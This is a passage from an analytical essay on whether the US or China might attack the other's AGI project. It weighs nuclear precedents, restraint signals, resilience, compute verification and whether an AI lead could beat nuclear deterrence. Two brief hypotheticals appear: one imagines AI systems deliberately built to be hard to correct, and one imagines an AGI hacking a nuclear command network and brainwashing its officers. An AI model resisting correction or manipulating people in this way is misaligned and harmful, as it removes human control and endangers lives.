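Iran had also become less able to defend itself or hit back. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed many of Iran's air defences. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States joined in, dropping 14 of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the underground sites at Fordow and Natanz. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during the war, but it gave advance warning before it retaliated against the United States by attacking a base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

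Early American estimates of the damage differed widely. A leaked intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where its enriched uranium was. Iran was again in conflict with the United States by March 2026, when it bombed Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

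### Who gets attacked

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, who favours a fast advance to AGI, analysed data from 1941 to 2000 in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme if they had previously fought that country, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests.

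China meets all three conditions in relation to the United States, since American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. But China also met them in 1964, and the United States decided not to attack. The conditions are probably better at explaining which programmes frighten other governments than whether those governments then use force. A target's ability to retaliate seems to explain more of the decision to use force.

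| Case | How the target could have retaliated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Invading Western Europe | No attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Attacking American allies and forces in Asia | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A few nuclear weapons and a long land war | Threats, then talks |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Very little, while at war with Iran | Air raid |
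| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Shelling Seoul | Negotiated freeze |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Missiles, in a war it would probably have lost | Air raid on a reactor |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Missiles, with weakened allies | Twelve-day air war |

None of the stronger states in these cases bombed a rival that already had nuclear weapons. They used open force against countries that could do them only limited harm in return, and Syria did not respond at all.

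North Korea's nuclear weapons evidently did not protect it from secret sabotage. It first tested one in 2006, and in 2017 the New York Times reported that President Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on its missile programme in 2014. Analysts disagree about whether the sabotage caused any of the missile failures that followed.

A record of attacks also misses the cases in which fear of an attack was enough to stop a state from arming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argue that if a state could clearly see a rival starting a dangerous weapons programme, its threat of war would deter the rival from starting. On their account, preventive wars happen because the evidence is unclear. A state may then attack a country that has no such programme, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. If they are right, the small number of attacks does not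 show that threats of preventive war are empty.

### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

The historical record supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for open war between the United States and China. Each could destroy many of the other's cities, and no government has ever run that risk to hold back a rival's technology. Their AI industries are also much harder to destroy than the single reactor outside Baghdad that Israel bombed in 1981. Bombing a data centre would destroy valuable chips, but the owner could have copies of the trained model elsewhere.

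Robert Johnson could recommend patience in 1964 because the American arsenal would still deter China after China had tested a bomb. An official who believed that a rival's AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence could not offer a president the same reassurance. The nuclear cases are therefore better evidence of how governments behave when waiting is uncomfortable than of what they would do if waiting seemed fatal.

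The target's nuclear weapons would also do less to deter the milder attacks. Neither the reported sabotage in North Korea nor Stuxnet led to war. On this evidence, secret sabotage of a rival's AI project is much more likely than an air raid on it.

A cyberattack on a rival's AI program would probably achieve little, if Iran's quick recovery from Stuxnet is any guide, though a delay of months could matter more in AI than it did in uranium enrichment.

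Iraq's reaction to the Osirak raid may be the most useful warning. The Chinese government has so far cared more about spreading AI through its economy than about building AGI, but an American attack on Chinese laboratories could persuade it that AGI is worth an all-out, secret national effort. The United States might also lose sight of that effort, just as international inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after June 2025. Americans currently learn a good deal about Chinese AI from visiting researchers, published papers and freely downloadable models, all of which Beijing could cut off.

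Chinese leaders would have similar reasons to hesitate. A successful attack on an American data centre would give Congress a strong argument for the Manhattan Project for AGI that its advisory commission proposed in 2024, and private companies that now compete with one another might start working for the Pentagon.

### Officials in simulated crises

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the American president.

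The participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government help. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and the participants' staffs presented courses of action.

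The participants had trouble judging whether China could meet its deadline and whether the American company really had AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. They often recommended speeding up American development through steps such as capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also suggested giving the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

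They all had the same reports, but how far they were prepared to go against China depended on how valuable they thought it was to reach AGI first. Those who expected AGI to give a lasting advantage more seriously considered options that might help American AI but risked a crisis with China. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

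This supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on what leaders believe, but it is weak evidence about how likely an attack is, because the exercise had no real Chinese government to respond and put no city at risk. Girven, also of RAND, describes the exercises as a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology outpaces their understanding. They are less useful for predicting what a particular president would do.

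The most worrying results are the participants' reactions to time pressure. Predd and colleagues report that participants who thought AGI would give the first state an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. In 1963 and 1964, American officials had more than a year to debate China's bomb, which gave Robert Johnson time to explain why the United States could tolerate it.

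## The view that reassurance and resilience are safer than threats

Robert Johnson thought the United States could tolerate a Chinese nuclear bomb. Several researchers want to make a lead in AI just as tolerable to the state that is behind, so that state has less reason to attack. The leading state could bind itself not to abuse its power, or both states could make themselves harder to cripple. They could also agree on limits and inspect each other's data centres for cheating.

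### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show credibly that it would not threaten another state's survival, even if its AI made doing so easy. They call this restraint and argue that it serves US interests, because a war with a near-equal would badly damage the United States even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

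A narrow promise of restraint could remove the strongest motive for preventive war, but it could not remove the fear Fearon describes of losing every later dispute.

Promises are easy to make, so a rival will look for signals that require a sacrifice from the government sending them. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, according to when the government makes the sacrifice and whether the sacrifice depends on what it does later.

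| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly vows to use AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | The government pays researchers to make its AI systems follow rules about sovereignty |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | It pays auditors to check those systems every year |
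| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | It puts AI chips in another country's custody and loses them if it attacks a rival |

Suppose that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage. Let G be what an aggressive American government would gain by using it to dominate China, and m what that government would lose by breaking its promise. In Patell and Guest's model, it keeps the promise if

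G ≤ m

A restrained government keeps the promise anyway, because it has nothing to gain from domination. So if m is large enough, China does not need to know which kind of government it faces.

A public vow probably doesn't make m large enough. If an aggressive government gained 100 from domination and lost 5 from a ruined reputation, it would break its word. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with the gains from powerful AI. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that already dominated them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

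Sunk and instalment costs are even less reassuring. The government pays them whether or not it exploits its lead, so they do not affect its choice. They also reveal little about its intentions. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20. A restrained government would spend up to 20 on a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate China later. It can therefore copy any signal that a restrained government would be willing to pay for.

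Even a sincere promise may not outlast the people who made it. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, L what China would lose if that happened, and c what it would cost China to attack now. China holds off if

p ≤ c/L

If domination would be five times as bad for China as war, China can accept at most a 20 per cent chance that a future American government will dominate it. The United States elects a president every four years, so the risk could easily exceed that limit. Overwhelming power might also change the aims of leaders who stay in office.

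China is easier to reassure if it is unsure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, which the calculation above treats as certain. If China puts the chance of such an advantage at 36 per cent, as in the earlier example, it can accept up to a 56 per cent chance that the US government will turn aggressive. The promise also has to last only until China catches up. It would have to last longer to reassure Russia.

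Restraint works best while leaders still doubt that a decisive advantage is coming, which is also when they are least likely to attack. If a visible intelligence explosion removed that doubt, the United States would need to offer stronger guarantees.

### Making a promise hard to break

Some of Patell and Guest's measures would give more people a chance to object before a president broke the promise. Congress could demand a larger role in any decision to strike first, but the law would have to cover attacks by autonomous machines, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. If China were ahead, its leaders would have to find other ways to reassure the United States, because they have no independent legislature to restrain them.

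Chips held abroad would be a stronger safeguard, since losing them would hurt the United States regardless of what its voters thought. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay there indefinitely, whereas a government that left money with a third party could wait to get it back and then attack. The United States might still try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

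The size of the deposit is the harder problem, because under the first formula the chips must be worth at least as much to an aggressive government as domination would be. Congress is unlikely to send anything that valuable abroad, and Patell and Guest admit that the idea is far outside current policy.

The United States could also try to make itself unable to dominate its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American developers might build only AI systems that refused to design superweapons, even when the military asked. A rival that could verify this would have much less to fear.

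But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and the rival would have to be sure that no secret system existed. An AI doing ordinary science might still invent something the military could use, or help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. A system that passed the guarantee on to every later generation would solve that last problem, but its developers would have to deliberately make it hard to correct, which could increase the danger of losing control.

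Guarantees may be easier to build into weapons. A missile that disables itself over Chinese territory only has to track its location, but one that fires only in response to an attack has to detect whether an attack has happened, and either side might try to feed it false information. Neither would reassure China much if the United States also had plenty of ordinary missiles.

Positive incentives avoid some of these difficulties. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller advises that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. If China received a steady share of the benefits of American AI, it would have something to lose by attacking. But China would still have to trust the United States not to cut off the benefits once Washington no longer feared an attack.

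### Riding out a rival's lead

In the mid-1950s, a surprise Soviet attack might have destroyed much of the American bomber force on the ground. The United States responded by dispersing its bombers and keeping some in the air, and it later protected its ability to retaliate by putting missiles in hardened silos and submarines.

Mazarr wants to do something similar for AI. Under his plan, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, the reverse of MAIM. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would disperse, conceal and defend its AI industry, with spare capacity to replace whatever an attack destroyed. Mazarr would also make society as a whole more resilient, through better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure, and practice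 at running essential services when some of their systems have failed.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, a name that echoes the Cold War idea of riding out a nuclear attack before responding. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow anyone down. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave later governments as many options as possible, so much of the strategy would be useful whether China was ahead or behind.

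The effect of resilience on the motive for war depends on which country has it. If the United States protects its data centres, China has less hope of stopping an American lead but just as much reason to fear one. If China protects its nuclear forces and power grids, it has less reason to fear that lead. The United States may therefore have an interest in Chinese resilience. Washington accepted similar reasoning in 1972, when it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that strictly limited both countries' defences against nuclear missiles.

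Mueller points out that most ways of protecting an AI industry add little to a country's ability to attack, so they should not alarm its rivals much. He also thinks the ability to trace attacks is useful under any strategy. Some ways to counter an enemy's forces, though, are more alarming than others. Better protection against drones might worry China very little, but a missile shield good enough to stop its retaliation would worry it a great deal.

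Resilience is also expensive, and a country pays most of the cost in advance. An attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed, so protecting half the targets may provide less than half the benefit. Mueller expects private companies to resist measures that make them less efficient.

Resilience may also come too slowly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that operators of American power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks, so some parts of American society may be becoming less resilient. Mazarr addresses the problem of time by arguing that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, though he accepts that a single clear threshold could change this. A large electrical transformer can take years to replace, so his plan would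 be least reliable in the fast intelligence explosion that MAIM is meant to prevent.

Supporters can reply that partial resilience is still worth having. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes it among measures that make sense under many views of the future. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also treats resilience as a competitive advantage, since a country that keeps functioning through accidents and attacks may do better in a long contest. Mueller suggests that the leading country avoid overselling the military potential of AGI. This requires almost nothing, and a president could do so immediately, but companies looking for investors have reason to exaggerate that potential.

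### Limits that both sides can check

A government that can check whether its rival is keeping to a limit has less need to trust the rival's promises. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage proposes that countries agree on basic safety and security standards for the most advanced AI and audit one another's compliance. The standards might require human oversight of AI systems, protection of the most capable models against theft, and safeguards that keep models from helping anyone make biological or chemical weapons. He thinks the United States and China could agree on some of this because neither wants the other to lose control of its AI.

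Computing power is the easiest thing to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that advanced AI requires it, that large data centres are hard to hide, and that governments can count chips and restrict access to them. Because a chip can perform only so many calculations a second, inspectors who know how many chips a country has can work out its total capacity. Brundage suggests comparing this capacity with the computing work the country has declared, and calls the unexplained remainder "dark compute".

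Even a small amount of unaccounted computing could still matter. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100 chips and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their work. The rest would equal the work of 50,000 chips, which at typical efficiency could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. That was the threshold at which President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs.

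Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. In their chapter of the same collection, they say that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI overlap. Inspectors could tell the two apart only by looking so closely that they would also learn industrial secrets and military weaknesses.

Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem in 1963. On-site inspections would help verify a ban on nuclear tests, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. An article in War on the Rocks observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Governments would have to make the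 same judgement about dark compute.

Better technology might reduce what inspectors need to see. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which special-purpose hardware in each data centre would support checks on its work. A separate data centre that both countries had inspected would run the checks without revealing the secrets involved. With serious effort, this could be ready within a few years. Amodo, an engineering firm with an interest in selling such equipment, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, which will repeat some of the chips' calculations to check what they were doing.

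Vaynman and Volpe propose avoiding the problem through narrower regulation. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would give military AI distinct hardware or other markers so that outsiders could recognise it. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The cartel would ease the security dilemma Jervis described but do little about an intelligence explosion in a civilian laboratory.

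### A deal to slow down together

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a more ambitious scheme, called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence until 2040. Countries declare their computing capacity and pause training new models. When training resumes, AI research is public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The project recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that lets each country take its time over safety without worrying that the other will race ahead.

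Plan A deals with the commitment problem by preventing the large shift in power that causes it. It also largely removes the worry that inspectors will steal research secrets, because the research is already public. The United States would have to give up most of its lead.

The plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also provides for the deal's collapse by letting each side destroy the computing capacity that the other has built since the deal began. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's chips. Or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. This would work much like Patell and Guest's proposal to hold chips abroad, except that both countries would offer computing capacity as security.

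In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests. He also argues that a rival could be tempted to seize vulnerable data centres, or to destroy them in a false alarm. The risk of destruction depends partly on the kill switches. China would gain little by disabling American chips first if the United States could still disable China's a minute later. This would require each side's control over its switch to survive an attack, as nuclear submarines would. Seizure would remain a problem, because a country that captured working chips could use them.

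Cheating might be less of a problem than it seems. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification would add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. They also report that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That holds only while the open projects are advancing. During a pause, a secret project might be the only one making progress, and the blogger hardlyworking1 warns in *Executive summary* that this risk grows the longer the pause lasts.

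William MacAskill has proposed a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion. Countries would be more likely to agree to one before anyone knows who will be ahead, when each has some reason to want rules that protect the loser. Once the explosion is under way, the leader has much less reason to accept such rules.

### Force in support of a rule

An agreement needs some response to cheating. Brundage would begin by cutting off a violator's supply of advanced chips or remotely disabling the ones it had. Sanctions and embargoes could follow. If a country's AI posed a clear and imminent threat to international security, a coalition of states that had kept the rules might threaten military action.

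Brundage concedes that enforcement may look much like a preventive strike. But he says enforcement responds to the breach of a well-defined standard, while a preventive strike happens partly because no such standard exists. A state under threat can avoid enforcement by obeying a rule that also binds its accusers, but it may be able to avoid a preventive war only by staying weak. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage under MAIM as self-defence, but each state would decide for itself when its rival had gone too far.

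Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments, in an article for TIME in March 2023. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. His proposal is harder to classify because members of the agreement would call the strike enforcement, while the country they bombed, which had never accepted the rule, would see it as preventive war.

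Yudkowsky argues that the ban would not favour any country, because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers. If he is right, a country building it threatens its neighbours whatever it intends, and its refusal to sign hardly matters. But a government that thinks it can control its AI will see only rivals bombing its most valuable industry.

A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about MAIM on the forum LessWrong, complained that Yudkowsky had not explained how to reach such an agreement, track the chips or detect cheating. A later draft treaty, on the website for Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, provides some of these details. Its *Article X* covers inspections of suspicious sites, intelligence from member states and confidential channels for informants, and requires officials to protect the commercial and state secrets they learn.

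Even a rule that the target has accepted can serve as a pretext for preventive war. In 2003 the United States said it was enforcing United Nations resolutions on Iraq's weapons, though inspectors were still working and most members of the Security Council wanted to give them more time. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. Israel attacked the next day, but it had been preparing for months. An independent body that judged the evidence and heard the accused country's answer would make such abuse harder, provided states waited for its decision.

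Military enforcement between the United States and China would carry much the same risk of nuclear war as a preventive strike. The threat of force would therefore be more credible against weaker countries. If the United States or China cheated, the other would probably have to rely on disabling chips, cutting off trade, or leaving the agreement and resuming the race.

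## Could an AI lead defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

The risk of nuclear war makes it hard to enforce rules on the United States or China, and it would also limit what either could do with an AI lead. If the trailing state could still destroy some of the leading state's cities, the leading state could not safely invade it or threaten its survival. The trailing state would then have less to fear from waiting and less reason to start a preventive war.

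Some people who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage think it would overcome nuclear deterrence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". For that to be true, the leader in AI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, block the order to launch them, shoot down nearly everything the rival launched, or combine these methods.

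### What a few surviving weapons are worth

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains how a large shift in power can cause a war, doubts that AGI would bring such a shift between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that a state with nuclear weapons can devastate its enemy's cities without first defeating its enemy's army. Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on its armed forces and allies, and so on its population and wealth. Now a state much weaker than its rival can be safe if some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

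Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it can neither invade the country nor make it stop building weapons. AGI might make the American economy many times larger, but the economic gap is already huge and has given Washington very little leverage. The example isn't perfect, since North Korea's artillery was the main deterrent to an American attack in 1994.

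Fearon compares a crisis between great powers in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose that each side would lose 100 in such a war. A ruler who values staying in power at 50 should accept a risk of up to about 33 per cent. A foreign government that would gain only 5 by removing him should stop at about 5 per cent, so the ruler can outbid it even if his army is weaker.

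Auctions can go badly when both sides care a lot about the outcome, as they might over Taiwan. The leader in AGI could still win disputes that mattered less to its rival, for instance by using better drones and targeting to seize marginal territory. China might therefore lose some later disputes but could still resist on the ones it cared about most.

This weakens the incentive for preventive war. In the earlier worked example, the declining state could get at most 1 from peace, so it would attack if it put the chance of escalation below 60 per cent. Suppose now that its nuclear weapons would let it keep a third of the later stakes. Peace would be worth up to 4, the same as it could expect from an attack that stayed limited. Any risk of escalation would then make it wait, and the leader's own nuclear weapons create that risk. Delaney lists fear of escalation among the main reasons why China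 might leave American data centres alone.

Fearon's argument therefore depends on whether a state's nuclear weapons would survive an attack planned with AGI.

### Finding every weapon at once

Missile silos do not move, so an attacker knows where they are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Submarines are the hardest targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs in 2025 and later discussed the difficulty of finding submarines in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that can detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface.

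*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues in detail that this could work. AI would make it much cheaper to design and build large fleets of satellites, some carrying lasers that can detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found.

A navy could respond with jamming or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home, where their forces can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China might put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no enemy could hunt them. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

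There is a precedent for a temporary advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough for a disarming strike. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. If China had the AI lead, it would have a harder search, because American submarines can sail straight into two oceans.

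AI looks more useful against the missile trucks that Russia and China drive around their territory. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can read, and a program that sorted it quickly could greatly shrink the area an attacker had to bomb. But either country can build dummy trucks, hang netting over roads, or move the real ones at night and under cloud cover. In a crisis, it could also shoot down satellites. Winter-Levy stresses that many of these measures need little technology, so a state could use them even if its AI were well behind. Bombers can also hide or stay in the air.

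Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that more data would ever give an attacker a complete picture. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book, explains his two reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, and the enemy will have planted some of it. To decide what to ignore, an attacker needs a theory of which sources to trust, and it cannot get that theory from the data.

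The second reason comes from theoretical computer science. A good program can easily match 20 identical trucks across two satellite passes, because it does not have to check all of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings. But an attacker would have to reconcile data from many passes and several kinds of sensor before the trucks moved, and in the worst cases the work grows faster than any realistic supply of computers.

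Lin points out that this result covers only the worst cases. Ordinary ones may be much easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. However, an approximate answer would be of little use to an attacker looking for the last submarine, and a defender would try to make the problem as hard as possible. Geist thinks AI would help most with making it harder. Another review, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), singles out Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would spread confusion instead of reducing it.

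Geist and Alvin Moon extended the argument to limits from physics as well as computation in a 2025 RAND paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. Fearon, who cites it, adds that AGI could not predict a choice made by a private coin toss. A truck crew could choose its next hiding place that way, although a satellite might still see the truck get there.

### The odds of a perfect strike

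Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of failure of no more than about 1 in 10,000 for each launcher.

Real failures would probably not be independent, because a flaw in the attacker's tracking software might spare many launchers at once. In the extreme case, the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. Each launcher still has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, but the chance of complete success rises from 37 per cent to 99 per cent.

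Correlated failures therefore help an attacker whose estimate of 99 per cent is right, but they also make that estimate hard to trust. If there is a one in five chance that the enemy's decoys have fooled the whole tracking system, the chance of complete success cannot be higher than 80 per cent, however well the system did in simulations. The attacker cannot rehearse against the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

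An attack on the command system could improve the odds much more. If the attacker also has a 90 per cent chance of stopping all launch orders, and failures are independent, the chance of retaliation falls from 63 per cent to about 6 per cent. This assumes that surviving crews would wait for orders. If there is an even chance that they would fire without them, the chance of retaliation rises to about 35 per cent.

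### Cutting off the order to fire

A nuclear command system collects warnings of an attack, helps leaders decide how to respond and carries their orders to the forces. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts. AI might help an attacker find the mobile and airborne posts. It would help less against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the bunker could survive a direct nuclear hit.

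Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. In 2026, AI systems became much better at breaking into networks. But states can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks, run several backups on different software, and use AI to look for their own weaknesses. Fearon suggests protecting radio orders with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. An attacker would also struggle to test its malware, because the victim might discover the intrusion and mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

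A successful cyberattack would probably disable the enemy's command system only temporarily. To disarm the enemy permanently, the attacker would have to destroy its weapons or overthrow its government before the system recovered. Even a few hours might help a lot if AI were also tracking the remaining launchers. Combining the two is more worrying than either alone, but both operations are very difficult and would have to succeed on the same day.

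Nuclear states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "dead hand", to trigger retaliation if an attack wiped out the leadership. An attacker could not be sure that cutting off orders would prevent a launch, and doing so might trigger one if the rival had a system like Perimeter.

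### Shooting down what is left

A missile defence would be more useful after a first strike, when it would have fewer missiles to stop. In the earlier example of 100 launchers with independent failures, if each launcher has one warhead and the defence stops 90 per cent of warheads, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. If each launcher has ten warheads, the chance rises only to about 52 per cent.

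Stopping 90 per cent would be extremely difficult, because a long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and travels at up to 20 times the speed of sound, often with decoys that resemble the warhead on radar. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still could not stop an attack by Russia.

Pimpale thinks the main obstacle is cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival's costs stayed the same.

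The numbers do not quite support this. Pimpale's example is an interceptor that costs $100,000, which would take a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and even that may be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, to show that between 31 and 51 per cent of their spending goes on making products and providing launches. If AI made all their research and administration free, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects AI to make components cheaper as well, but a tenfold cut would require very large savings in manufacturing. A rival whose AI was only a few months behind would also soon have lower costs.

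A state that could no longer rely on ordinary missiles would look for other ways to deliver a bomb, such as manoeuvring missiles that are harder to track or small bombs hidden in the enemy's country. Fearon notes that governments have never managed to keep out smuggled drugs, and that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. These methods are effective against a missile shield, but hiding nuclear weapons in foreign ports would make the world much more dangerous than it is now.

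### If AI outruns the countermeasures

Nearly all these countermeasures take time, so Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military power with how fast the threatened state adapts. In an intelligence explosion, the leader might gain military power much faster than its rival could adapt, and the rival would be unusually vulnerable for a time.

A rival might not notice that an AI leader was gaining the ability to defeat its nuclear forces. It could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors going up and would have years to respond, but it could not see the leader writing better software to analyze data it already collected. Because such software needs no factories, this possibility weakens the case for stable deterrence more than a fleet of orbiting interceptors does.

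The leading state would still have to turn the software's output into a plan of attack, rehearse thousands of steps and persuade a president to approve the plan. Military organisations seldom do this quickly, and Winter-Levy says nobody can know how long it would take.

AI might also produce a weapon or method that nobody has thought of. Fearon accepts this but thinks it is a poor basis for policy. He imagines an AGI that breaks into a nuclear command network and, when the owner disconnects the network from the outside world, brainwashes the officers who run it. He has no answer to that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be anyone's biggest problem in such a world. He also argues that nobody should want to win a race to a power so great, since no institution could be trusted to control it. Setting aside weapons that nobody has thought of is sensible in a debate, but a government in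 Beijing that feared one would still have to decide what to do about it.

Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming paper by Coates finds that the technical conditions for a decisive strategic advantage are unlikely to hold. The leader in AI would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation below the level it considered disastrous. This is less demanding than destroying every weapon, and how much less depends on how much harm the leader would accept.

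Strategists have argued for decades about whether destroying most of a rival's nuclear arsenal is worthwhile. The more common view among academics is that destroying 90 per cent is nearly pointless, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long been to target enemy nuclear forces anyway, to limit the damage they could do. Losing two cities is clearly better than losing 20, but few presidents would choose to lose two. Delaney expects that even using swarms of tiny drones to disable the weapons might leave dozens of warheads working.

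Leaders might also become less reluctant to use nuclear weapons if an attack would kill fewer people. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles could destroy silos with small warheads and little fallout, and might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. But any weapon the attacker missed would still be as dangerous to it as before.

### Dominance without a war

A state with superintelligence might not need to disarm its rival. Its economy could grow so large that other countries have to accept its terms, or the state could turn its rival's citizens against their government.

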